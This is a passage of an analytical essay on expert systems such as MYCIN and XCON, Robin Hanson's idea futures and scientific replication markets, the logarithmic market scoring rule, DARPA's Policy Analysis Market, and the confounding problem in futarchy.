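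Even perfect advice would have saved doctors little work. Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research* that automating diagnosis did not help doctors much because it is a small part of their job. MYCIN's builders also had aims outside medicine. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) value the system in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* as a source of data on how far people can program intelligent behavior. The group separated its reasoning program from its medical rules, and the resulting "shell," EMYCIN, let other builders load rules from their own fields.

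### XCON at Digital Equipment

DEC had a problem that suited rules much better. Customers chose their own combinations of parts, so most systems were one of a kind, and orders often left out a necessary part or included incompatible ones. Staff called technical editors checked each order and drew up assembly instructions. This work had become a bottleneck, and DEC had failed several times to automate it with conventional programs.

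XCON worked forward from the order. At each step it searched for rules whose conditions matched the current state of the configuration and applied one, generally the most specific if several matched. One rule, for instance, made XCON check for panel space when it was about to place a certain kind of terminal connector and had found enough free slots of the right type, but had not yet given the connector any panel space. A typical order had about 90 components and took around 1,000 steps. XCON almost never had to undo a step, because the experts' knowledge was enough to get the parts in the right order the first time.

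In late 1979 six experts checked how XCON had configured 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human editors normally worked out. McDermott and DEC fixed the errors after each batch of ten orders, so the program was still changing during the test. The experts were impressed, and people at DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon.

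The program did much worse at first. Between May and December 1980, staff in the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell about equally into five groups, two of which (data-entry errors and confusion by the person complaining) were not the program's fault. That leaves a real fault in roughly a quarter of orders. Fifty orders had been too few to reveal the unusual combinations that turned up later.

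One complaint was that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. When an incomplete order arrived, plant staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so a plan for the complete machine was useless to them. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. McDermott's team had to make the program configure these orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them.

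XCON improved to 95–98% accuracy and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The savings are less certain. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year, while DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. Such figures depend on what DEC would otherwise have spent on editors, delays and wrongly assembled machines, which nobody could observe. DEC kept paying for XCON year after year and extended it to more of its computers, which is better evidence of its value than the dollar figures.

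### The cost of keeping rules current

McDermott had expected rules to be easy to add, and at first they were, but adding them one at a time left a tangle. When the Carnegie Mellon team rewrote XCON in 1980, they cut it from about 750 rules to 500 while giving it new abilities. By December it was back up to 850. It had 2,500 rules by about 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. By then about half the rules changed every year, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language to make the changes easier.

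XCON's rules changed because DEC kept bringing out new computers and components, and each needed rules about how it fitted with the rest. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit calls upkeep probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON. DEC later set up a training program with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

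By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, the bill would have been about $6 million, well below even the lower estimate of XCON's savings, so upkeep didn't make XCON a bad investment. But few companies had a problem this large to spread the cost over. Many bought expert-system software to save on scarce specialists, then had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain it.

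McDermott acknowledged that luck was involved. DEC nearly asked for a program to configure an older line of computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. McDermott thought that if it had, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON. According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. Many companies therefore judged expert systems by their performance on a task that McDermott called "a perfect size."

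### The boom and Japan's Fifth Generation

Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Japan's trade ministry had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build computers that were designed for logical reasoning, had many processors working in parallel, and could be used in ordinary language. Feigenbaum's warnings about the project helped persuade American politicians to spend money, and Britain and the European Community launched their own programs.

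Japan spent roughly $400 million over the decade. Its engineers built working parallel machines, but there was no commercial market for them, and by 1992 ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to make specialized ones hard to justify. The ministry eventually gave the software away.

The project's failure is weak evidence on whether specialists' knowledge can be written down as rules, because the project bet mainly on hardware. XCON's history suggests that hardware was the wrong bottleneck to address. When DEC moved the program to one of its own VAX computers, an average order took about 15 minutes to process, which was too slow. Tests suggested that a more efficient version of the underlying software would cut this to about a minute and a half on the same ordinary machine. No similar improvement reduced the work of interviewing experts and revising rules.

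At a conference in 1984, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) described a worst case. In it, the Japanese project and the American military's self-driving vehicles failed, the startups collapsed, and researchers renamed their projects to escape the backlash. He presented this as unlikely, but most of it had happened within about five years.

### Why most systems fell into disuse

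Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to trace a group of commercial expert systems from a catalog compiled in 1987. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. Forecasters had expected the market for expert systems to reach $4 billion, but it reached only about a tenth of that.

Gill found that so many systems were short-lived mainly because users didn't accept them, developers left, the handover from developers to maintainers was botched, or the company's priorities changed. Technical or economic failure did not explain the pattern. Prediction markets inside companies later ran into some of the same problems. Managers describing an abandoned project may prefer some explanations to others, and a telephone survey can't fully correct for that. It is also unclear how bad a one-third survival rate is, since other custom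 software of the period may not have lasted much longer.

Technical critics blame the brittleness of expert systems, which can give unreliable answers at the edge of their subject without warning because they have no general knowledge to fall back on. A program with rules only for infections can't detect that a patient has been poisoned. The most ambitious attempt to fix this was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday common sense. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take 2,000 years of human effort, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but it never reached that second stage.

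Brittleness explains why expert systems stayed confined to narrow subjects. It explains Gill's results less well, because the systems in the catalog already covered narrow subjects and companies still abandoned many of them. The difficulty of maintenance explains those results better. Even excellent rules go out of date unless someone updates them, and the people who could do so were expensive and easily hired away.

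Cheap general-purpose computers ruined the companies that sold special workstations for running Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. They are also a popular explanation for the decline of expert systems, but users could move their rules to a cheaper machine, and many had never owned an expensive one. A British survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins supported an earlier finding that specialized workstations had made very little impact on British business, where most users ran expert-system shells on personal computers. Cheaper hardware should have helped those users. Yet *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, another survey of British organizations, found that they used expert systems very little, and often only in routine roles.

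Some expert systems also fitted poorly into the work around them. MYCIN dealt with a small part of a doctor's day, and XCON at first planned machines that the factory couldn't yet build. In large companies, many people handle parts of the same transaction. Senator gives the example of an airline booking, which several agents may change over several days and for which the essential technology is a shared database. A separate program that gives good advice about one step is easy to ignore. Poor fit and costly upkeep also make each other worse, since a manager has little reason to keep paying for updates to a program that few people use.

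### What survived

The collapse looks less complete when judged by the systems businesses used. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use and describes many as having a profound impact, with some cutting the time for a task from days to minutes. The survey probably overstates the technology's success, since people seldom publish articles about systems their company has dropped. But it shows that expert systems other than XCON worked.

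The method also remained in use under other names. The historical account in Communications of the ACM calls the end of the boom brutal, but adds that companies kept automating processes with explicit rules in the 1990s under the label "business logic," and that such rules became central to network security. Oracle and other companies built rule processing into their databases. On this view, the industry and the label collapsed, but programmers kept using the useful part of the technique and stopped calling it AI.

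The survival of rules in ordinary software fulfills only part of the original promise of expert systems. A rule that sends any payment above $10,000 to a manager for approval has the same form as one of MYCIN's rules, but it records a company's policy rather than a specialist's judgment. The survival of such rules is therefore weak evidence that institutions learned to share rare expertise by writing it down.

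### Expert systems on the four tests

Expert systems did better than Delphi on accuracy. MYCIN matched specialists in a blind comparison on the same cases with the same information, which is close to the ideal described at the start. The evidence for XCON is weaker, because nobody published a comparison with human editors working on the same orders, but XCON was good enough for DEC to rely on.

Expert systems were narrow by design. They worked on subjects with clear boundaries where experts could recognize a mistake, such as configuring a computer. Deciding whether to go to war or predicting the economy twenty years ahead meets neither condition, and nothing in the record of MYCIN or XCON suggests that a few hundred rules would help much with such questions.

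Delphi stayed in use for decades with little proof of its accuracy, while hospitals never adopted MYCIN despite its good results, and most of the early commercial expert systems were gone within about five years. An expert system's rules need constant upkeep, whereas a Delphi panel needs none between questions.

XCON offers the best evidence that an expert system had a practical effect, because its output directly determined how DEC assembled its machines. However, the size of the benefit comes only from DEC's own estimates. There is no such evidence for MYCIN, which could not have changed what happened to patients because nobody used it in routine care.

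## Idea futures: betting on disputed questions in science

MYCIN and XCON stored knowledge that specialists could mostly agree on. Robin Hanson suggested that specialists bet on the questions they disagreed about. *Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson 1990) described public markets in scientific claims, with odds that journalists and officials would treat as the current consensus. Hanson was then a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute in California, and published a revised version in 1995.

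Hanson complained that universities and funders reward the wrong thing. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, so a researcher can build a career on a good story that later turns out to be false. Peer reviewers risk nothing personally when they make their judgments. Someone who backs an unpopular idea and is proved right decades later gets little reward, and may have lost their job in the meantime.

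The main example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about three decades before the theory was accepted in the 1960s. Hanson suspects that some geologists found the theory plausible but thought saying so would hurt their careers. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of being right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to leave the 20% unchallenged or bet money to lower it.

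Hindsight makes this example look more persuasive than it is, because most theories that experts call impossible really are wrong. But the plan accounts for this, since cranks would lose their stakes to people with better judgment, and nobody would have to decide in advance who the cranks were.

### How a claim would trade

A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. If the "true" coupon then trades at $3.20, its price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Traders can profit before the claim is settled by selling a coupon after its price rises.

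Someone has to word the claim carefully, and a judging organization has to agree beforehand to rule on it by a certain date. The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, up to a fixed percentage. This gives traders a reason to sell their holdings before the judging date, much as legal costs encourage people to settle out of court.

Small markets can't afford judges, so Hanson borrowed a solution called the "audit lottery." Suppose traders have staked $10 in total, the judge charges $5, and the fee can't exceed 10% of the pot. The whole $10 is bet on a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If the bet wins, 10% of the pot pays the judge and every coupon is worth five times as much. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and no one needs a verdict. Traders in a small market therefore face the possibility of an expensive, careful judgment without having to pay for one every time.

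### Paying for answers without picking researchers

The markets were also meant to change how science is funded. In a story Hanson tells, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. It spends millions subsidizing bets on the answer instead of choosing a laboratory or a method.

The odds that the mass exceeds a certain value settle at about 5%. A laboratory estimates that it could measure the mass for about $300,000. It runs the experiment in secret and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. By then the market odds have fallen to 4%. The laboratory bets against a high mass, which moves the odds to 2.5%, then publishes its result and tries to convince everyone. When the odds reach 0.7%, it begins to sell, and it ends up with $400,000, more than the experiment cost.

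The foundation has paid for an answer, and a laboratory with a bad method would have lost its own money. However, the laboratory profits only if other traders believe it within a reasonable time. Otherwise it must take a loss or wait, possibly for years.

### Objections Hanson answered

Hanson answers more than thirty objections in the paper, some better than others. One objection is that rich people would set the odds. Hanson replies that they would have to risk their money to do so, and that anyone who knew better could take it from them. Another is that someone might harm patients to slant a medical trial they had bet on. Hanson would limit stakes on the few claims where this danger was high, and points out that people can already bet against a drug company's shares.

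Opinions on some questions may never converge. Judges could then declare a question too vague to settle, but Hanson concedes that this fails if it never becomes clear whether an answer is coming. He advises favoring questions close to direct observation, such as a bond angle in a new molecule, and being wary of questions like the nature of consciousness.

Questions that take a long time to settle are a harder problem. Hanson estimates that the price of a claim that takes ten years to settle would move about 1.5% a day, like an ordinary share, which should be enough to interest traders. Traders could also stake shares instead of cash, so their money would keep growing while they waited. But over longer periods, the annual return for being right becomes very small. Suppose a coupon costs 20 cents on the dollar and a geologist is convinced that the true chance is 40%. By the geologist's estimate,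 the bet doubles the stake on average. If payment comes in fifty years, that is only about 1.4% a year more than the stake would have earned otherwise.

### A market that works with few traders

In a market with few traders, someone who wants to bet may also find nobody to bet with, and anyone who does turn up may be better informed. In 1990 Hanson suggested using a program, paid for by a sponsor, that always offers to trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) supplied a good rule for such a program, the logarithmic market scoring rule.

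The program sells shares that each pay $1 if a given outcome happens. It keeps count of how many it has sold on each outcome (q₁, q₂ and so on) and computes a running total, which Gnosis' *LMSR Primer*, a guide for software developers, gives as:

C = b · ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + …)

A trade costs C after the trade minus C before it. The price of one more share in the first outcome is exp(q₁/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. These prices always add up to $1, so people can read them as probabilities. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the prices.

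For a yes/no question with b = 100, both prices start at 50 cents and C starts at 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader who thinks "yes" is 70% likely buys "yes" shares until their price reaches 70 cents. This takes about 84.7 shares and raises C to about 120.4, so the trader pays about $51.10, or roughly 60 cents a share. If the answer is yes, the shares pay about $84.70 and the trader makes about $33.60. If it is no, the trader loses the $51.10.

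Traders make the most on average by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. The trader in this example expects to make about $8.20 by stopping at 70%, but only $5.40 by going to 80%. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts in the same way.

If the answer is yes, a trader who moves the price from one probability to another earns b · ln(new/old). Suppose b is $100, and one trader moves the price from 50% to 70% before a second moves it to 90%. The second trader earns $25.1, and the sponsor pays the two a total of $58.8, the same amount a single trader would have earned by moving the price from 50% to 90%. The price can't exceed 100%, so the sponsor can lose at most 100 · ln 2, or about $69.3, however many people trade. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the limit is b · ln n.

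This makes the subsidy in the neutrino story easy to calculate. For the laboratory to earn $400,000 by moving the odds of a high mass from 4% to 0.1%, b would have to be about $10 million. If the market had opened at 50%, the foundation would be risking about $7 million. Most of that would go to the people who brought the odds down to 4%, possibly with knowledge they already had. The foundation can set the reward for moving the odds, but it can't ensure that the money pays for new experiments.

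### The Foresight Exchange, DAGGRE and SciCast

The first public trial used play money. Sean Morgan and other enthusiasts in Calgary started a website in 1994 that became the Foresight Exchange, where players could add their own claims. By June 1996 it had over 1,500 players and more than 200 questions, according to Hanson's *Idea Futures*. Hanson thought its odds were often too optimistic but good considering that nobody could win any money.

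*Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (Bell 2002) lists some of the Exchange's prices from April 2002. Players gave the success of cold fusion a 12% chance, a female US president before 2014 a 41% chance, and the crowning of Prince Charles an 83% chance. Only the last has happened. Three claims are too few to show whether the odds were well calibrated, but in 2001 the computer scientist David Pennock and colleagues had compared many more of the Exchange's prices with outcomes and found a fairly good match.

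US intelligence paid for two larger trials at George Mason University, where Hanson had become a professor. DAGGRE was one of the teams in the forecasting tournament that began in 2011, and most of its questions were about world politics. Its market used the logarithmic rule and let people bet on how events were connected, such as the chance of a war if a certain government fell. Under this rule, such a bet doesn't change the odds that the government will fall. After two years the sponsors dropped DAGGRE and other rivals and kept the team that had found the superforecasters. The teams had recruited different people, so the result doesn't show that DAGGRE lost because of its market.

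SciCast followed, with questions on science and technology. More than 10,000 people registered. Its forecasts were clearly better than giving every answer an equal chance, though that is an easy standard to beat. SciCast closed in 2015 when its funding ended.

### Markets on whether findings replicate

None of these trials tested Hanson's central claim, that betting would give a better picture of what scientists know. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (Almenberg et al., 2009) identified a major obstacle. A market needs an event that settles the bet, but a single event rarely settles a scientific hypothesis. One of the paper's suggestions was to bet on the result of a particular experiment.

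Many published findings in psychology were failing when other researchers repeated the work, and a large project was repeating studies from three leading journals. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets, opened in 2012 and 2014, on whether 44 of these studies would replicate, meaning produce a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Just under 50 psychologists traded in each round, with $100 each from the organizers. Before trading, they answered a survey about how likely each finding was to replicate.

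Of the 41 replications that were complete when the paper came out, 16 succeeded. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of them (71%), while the average survey answer was on the right side for 23 of 40 (58%). But predicting that every finding would fail would have been right 25 times out of 41 (61%), better than the survey and not very far behind the market. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychology, makes a similar point about social psychology, where it puts the success rate at 25%.

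*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of three later projects with those of the 2012 and 2014 markets. The last column below shows how many findings in each project someone would have got right by giving the same answer for all of them, chosen with hindsight.

| Findings tested | Number | Markets right | Surveys right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
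| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 28 | 23 | 25 |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classic and recent psychology | 24 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| All | 103 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 62 (60%) |

The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be luck. Markets had a clearer advantage in the average gap between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. Much of that advantage came from how the researchers had combined the survey answers. When Gordon and colleagues counted each answer as a yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the surveys' average gap fell to 0.39.

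Much of the information traders contributed was already available in the original papers' p-values. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong result, replicated about 74% of the time, while the rest replicated 28% of the time. Betting on the stronger results and against the others would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The markets were still somewhat better at ranking findings by how likely they were to replicate, with a correlation with the outcomes of 0.58, compared with 0.46 for this rule.

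Prices were most informative when they were low. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, compared with 25 of the 72 priced higher. Traders were too optimistic overall, giving the average finding a 63% chance of replicating when about 49% did.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used market prices to choose which studies to repeat. After 162 social scientists had traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, the researchers repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the rest. The random picks gave traders a reason to bet on studies with middling prices. Ten of the top 12 replicated, against four of the bottom 12. The market predicted slightly better than the survey, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.202, but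 the gap was too small to be sure of with 26 studies. The researchers concluded that simple polls might work as well and be cheaper.

The largest attempt came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 social science papers. Charles Twardy, who had helped run DAGGRE and SciCast, led a team that used surveys and markets, while a team in Melbourne had small groups hold structured discussions of each paper. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. The two methods tied on a measure of how well their forecasts ranked the papers. The researchers scored 3,000 papers but had only 37 suitable replications to check the forecasts against.

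The forecasts did worse in another test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), which covered classic findings on social behavior and decision-making. Traders expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but only 57% did. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.26 for survey answers. Chandrashekar and colleagues regard markets as a complement to replications, not a substitute for them.

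Computer programs have had mixed results at predicting which scientific claims will replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that the automated methods DARPA had funded, including markets in which only bots traded, could not predict this. In a more recent public competition, described in Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, none of ten teams beat an uninformed forecast of 50% in the first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third, whose results came out in August 2026. Mixing people and bots may help. Giles, Pennock and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets with both kinds of trader mostly matched or beat markets with bots alone.

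### Why no field uses the odds as its consensus

Hanson wrote that idea futures would be a success once the markets were known as a good place to find the latest thinking on some issues, and once their odds reliably predicted later consensus elsewhere. No scientific field has reached that point. Replication markets typically stay open for about two weeks, and the people who run them are mostly researchers interested in markets or replication.

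Supporters first blame gambling law for the failure of idea futures to catch on. American courts generally define gambling by a prize, an element of chance and a stake, and Bell found it unclear whether predicting science counts as chance or skill. This uncertainty must have discouraged companies from investing. But betting on science had been legal in Britain for some thirty years when Hanson wrote, and bookmakers there took such bets mainly for publicity. They liked bets on UFOs and yetis and avoided cold fusion. The commercial exchanges that now take bets on elections have not produced a market that geologists or psychologists consult, either.

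Thin trading is no longer much of an obstacle. Each market that Dreber and colleagues ran had between 18 and 40 active traders and still gave usable odds. Later replication markets used Hanson's rule. With the rule's parameter b set at $100, a sponsor could open yes/no markets on 3,000 claims and lose at most about $208,000, which is a small sum for a research agency and far less than the replications would cost.

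Slow and unclear answers are a better explanation, and they account for the retreat from questions like continental drift to questions like whether one experiment will work twice. Even replication questions are less clear-cut than they look. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied thirteen definitions of a successful replication to the same body of work and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. A market can still pay out by a rule fixed in advance, but its odds then give the chance that a result will meet that rule, which may not be what a scientist wants to know.

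Replication markets can pay out within months, but they remain experiments, most likely because few scientists or funders want them. Trading doesn't help scientists get tenure, and funders who want to know what researchers expect can get almost the same information by asking them, as some already do. The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of study results by survey, including one in 2026 on *The Impact of Journal Involvement on Availability of Replication Materials*.

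The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, due to open its first round in December 2026, is a closer descendant of Hanson's funding idea. It offers $500,000 in pilot prizes for computer models that best forecast the results of social science trials, with more than $1 million promised for later rounds. Like the foundation in the neutrino story, the sponsor pays for good answers without choosing who will find them. But the tournament scores entries against trials others have already paid for, so it needs no betting and doesn't fund new experiments.

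### Idea futures on the four tests

Hanson promised that the odds would predict at least as well as any other measure of consensus available at the time. This has roughly held for predicting which studies replicate, where markets have usually matched or slightly beaten surveys of the same people. But the surveys and the original studies' p-values are almost as accurate, and markets are too expensive and difficult to run for such a small gain.

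The evidence is very narrow for a proposal about science as a whole. Nearly all of it concerns whether experiments in psychology, economics and related fields will produce a significant result a second time. Nobody has run a well-funded market for decades on a theory that divides a field, so Hanson's claim about cases like Wegener's remains untested.

Idea futures have depended on enthusiasts and research grants. They have clearly had an effect in only one case, the choice of which online experiments to repeat, where market prices determined 24 of the 26 selections. The prices did separate stronger findings from weaker ones, but the researchers didn't run a second set of replications chosen by poll or p-value, so nobody knows whether the market chose better than those methods would have.

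## The Policy Analysis Market and the plan to govern by betting odds

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon agency that later paid for the replication forecasts, began funding markets meant to inform decisions such as whether to move American troops out of Saudi Arabia.

Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing program, had persuaded DARPA that prediction markets were worth trying. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, was one of two firms that won contracts. It brought in Hanson, and its project became the Policy Analysis Market, or PAM. Much of what is known about the design comes from Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, a participant's account, but frank about what went wrong.

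### What people would have traded

PAM was to cover Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey, according to website text quoted in Reason (2003). The team had first wanted to cover the whole world, but someone had to judge afterward how unstable each country had been, and the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for this.

Traders would predict five things for each country in each quarter, making forty contracts a quarter: military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. Other contracts would cover US GDP, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism, for a total of about a hundred basic markets.

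The team cared most about combinations of these. It wanted people to bet on how stable Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left, what that would do to its neighbors, and how oil prices would respond. In this kind of conditional market, everyone gets their money back if the troops stay. A second market could take bets that count only if the troops stay, and an official could compare the two prices.

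Eight yes/no events have 256 possible combinations of outcomes, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Nobody could find enough traders for a separate market on each combination, so the team planned a program that would always offer to trade, as in Hanson's market scoring rule.

### What the team tested

The first trial failed. A dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. They used a system close to Net Exchange's earlier markets for complex packages of goods.

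The team then compared new designs in the laboratory. Six traders had five minutes to set prices for the 256 possible combinations of outcomes of eight events. Only 255 of these prices were independent, because probabilities add up to 100%. The automated market maker was the most accurate design. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) also describes comparisons with simple markets and with individuals who reported their own probabilities. These experiments suggest that a few people can set many prices sensibly. They can't show whether the public knows anything useful about Syria, because the experimenters gave the traders the information the market was supposed to combine.

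The organizers planned to have a hundred testers start on September 1, 2003, with $100 each from the organizers, and to open trading to the public on January 1, 2004. The team had budgeted only $50,000 to subsidize trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

### Two days in July

PAM was politically vulnerable before the public had heard of it. DARPA had put it, with the rest of a program called FutureMAP, in an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for his role in the Iran-Contra affair. That office also ran Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project that alarmed Congress. The Senate, but not the House, had already voted to cut off the office's funding.

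On July 28, 2003, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan told reporters about PAM's website, where a sample screen listed possible contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of Jordan's king and a North Korean missile attack. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan calls the plan "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden calls it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism."

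They objected that betting on killings was wrong in itself and that it would insult the king of Jordan, an ally. The website promised that DARPA would not know traders' identities, so they argued that terrorists could profit from an attack they were planning or place bets to mislead the authorities. They also said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI, not buy contracts. Wyden thought the evidence that such markets could predict the future was "pretty sketchy at best."

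The defense secretary canceled the program the next morning. Hanson recalls that nobody in Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether the offending parts could be dropped, and that DARPA said nothing in PAM's defense. Senator Ron Wyden's office celebrated the end of an "$8 million program" selling futures on terror attacks in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003). DARPA had spent about $600,000 on PAM by then. The $8 million was a request for all of FutureMAP over the next two years.

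Hanson's answer to the "terrorism futures" label is that PAM was never going to offer bets on individual attacks. Net Exchange's president had put the lurid examples in the faint background of a sample screen to add color. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) quotes Hanson blaming "unfortunate examples used on the Web site." (The same article mentions that a commercial exchange was by then taking bets on whether Poindexter would keep his job through August.)

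The planned contracts mostly support Hanson, since they covered subjects such as economic growth in Turkey. But the senators hadn't invented the examples, and one of the planned contracts did concern terrorist casualties. DARPA had also encouraged the misunderstanding. In May it had described FutureMAP to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel, and its cancellation notice, which the blog beSpacific reproduced, described the aim as "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks."

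The fear that terrorists would get rich was weak because bets were limited. Deliberately misleading bets were a more reasonable worry, since small stakes also give honest traders little reason to correct a false price. For this reason, the team ran laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start. The moral objection applied regardless of the size of the stakes, and the designers had no answer ready.

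### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Hanson proposed a more ambitious use for conditional markets in a 2000 paper on a form of government called futarchy. Voters would still choose the goals. Their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure, inequality and the environment, and officials would calculate it after the fact. For each proposed policy, one market would estimate future welfare if the policy became law, and another if it did not. The policy would become law when the first estimate was clearly higher.

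Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that many countries stay poor because they adopt policies that informed people knew were bad. Putting those people in charge wouldn't help much, since they might serve themselves. Betting would avoid having to choose the experts in advance, as in Hanson's plan for science. The plan needs a way to settle the bets, and Hanson thinks it is not that hard to tell a rich, satisfied country from a poor, miserable one.

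Hanson's evidence that markets predict well comes from racetracks, orange juice futures, elections and printer sales at Hewlett-Packard. In those cases traders predicted something that was going to happen anyway. Under futarchy, they would have to compare what happens if a policy is adopted with what happens if it is not, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

### When a good policy looks harmful

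Suppose unemployment is 4% in good times and 8% in bad times, each equally likely. A jobs policy lowers it by one percentage point in either case. The government is more willing to act when unemployment is high, so there is a 10% chance it adopts the policy in good times and a 90% chance in bad times.

Traders know all of this, but they have to bet before they know which kind of times are coming. If the government adopts the policy, there is a 90% chance that times are bad. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that times are good. So a perfect pair of conditional markets will show:

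Unemployment with the policy: 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 7% = 6.6%

Unemployment without it: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4%

The policy appears to raise unemployment by 2.2 points when it actually lowers it by one. Adoption is a sign of bad times, which adds 3.2 points to the apparent effect. No trader has made a mistake, and more money or better-informed traders at that date wouldn't change the prices.

Statisticians know this problem from medicine, where people who take a drug are often sicker than people who don't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, applies it to Tesla. Traders might expect a lower share price if the board fires Elon Musk, even though firing him could be good for the shares, because a board that fired him might be feuding with him and about to damage the company in other ways. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, by Anders_H (2015), had already made the general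 point, using an imaginary futarchy that makes the wrong choice in a presidential election.

Hanson, who had discussed the problem since 1999, calls it decision selection bias. If traders already know that times are bad, the markets correctly show 7% with the policy and 8% without. The bias appears only when the decision-makers will know something that prices don't yet reflect. Hanson therefore recommends announcing exactly when the decision will come, letting insiders trade, or handing the decision to the market.

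Dynomight replied that handing over the decision isn't enough, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A contract on each pays $1 for heads, but the organizer will flip only the coin with the higher final price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the slightly better choice. Yet if traders may learn the truth about B before the market closes, a B contract is a bargain even at 90 cents. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and the buyer will make 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

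Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that acting on the early prices would be a mistake, but he attributes the problem to new information arriving between the price and the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organizer can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option.

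That is a good answer for coins and probably for a company that can stop taking in new information for an afternoon. It is harder to apply to governments, because ministers get confidential briefings up to the moment they decide, and few would want the officials who write those briefings to bet on them.

### Deciding some cases at random

Deciding at random breaks the link between the decision and the state of the economy. Suppose the government sometimes decides by flipping a coin, and bets count only in those cases. Good times are then as likely with the policy as without it, so the markets show 5% with the policy and 6% without.

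Half of these coin flips give the worse result. Hanson once suggested making such cases rare by rolling two dice and flipping the coin only on a double one. But traders would then get their money back 35 times in 36, so a sponsor would have to offer much bigger payouts to make their research worthwhile.

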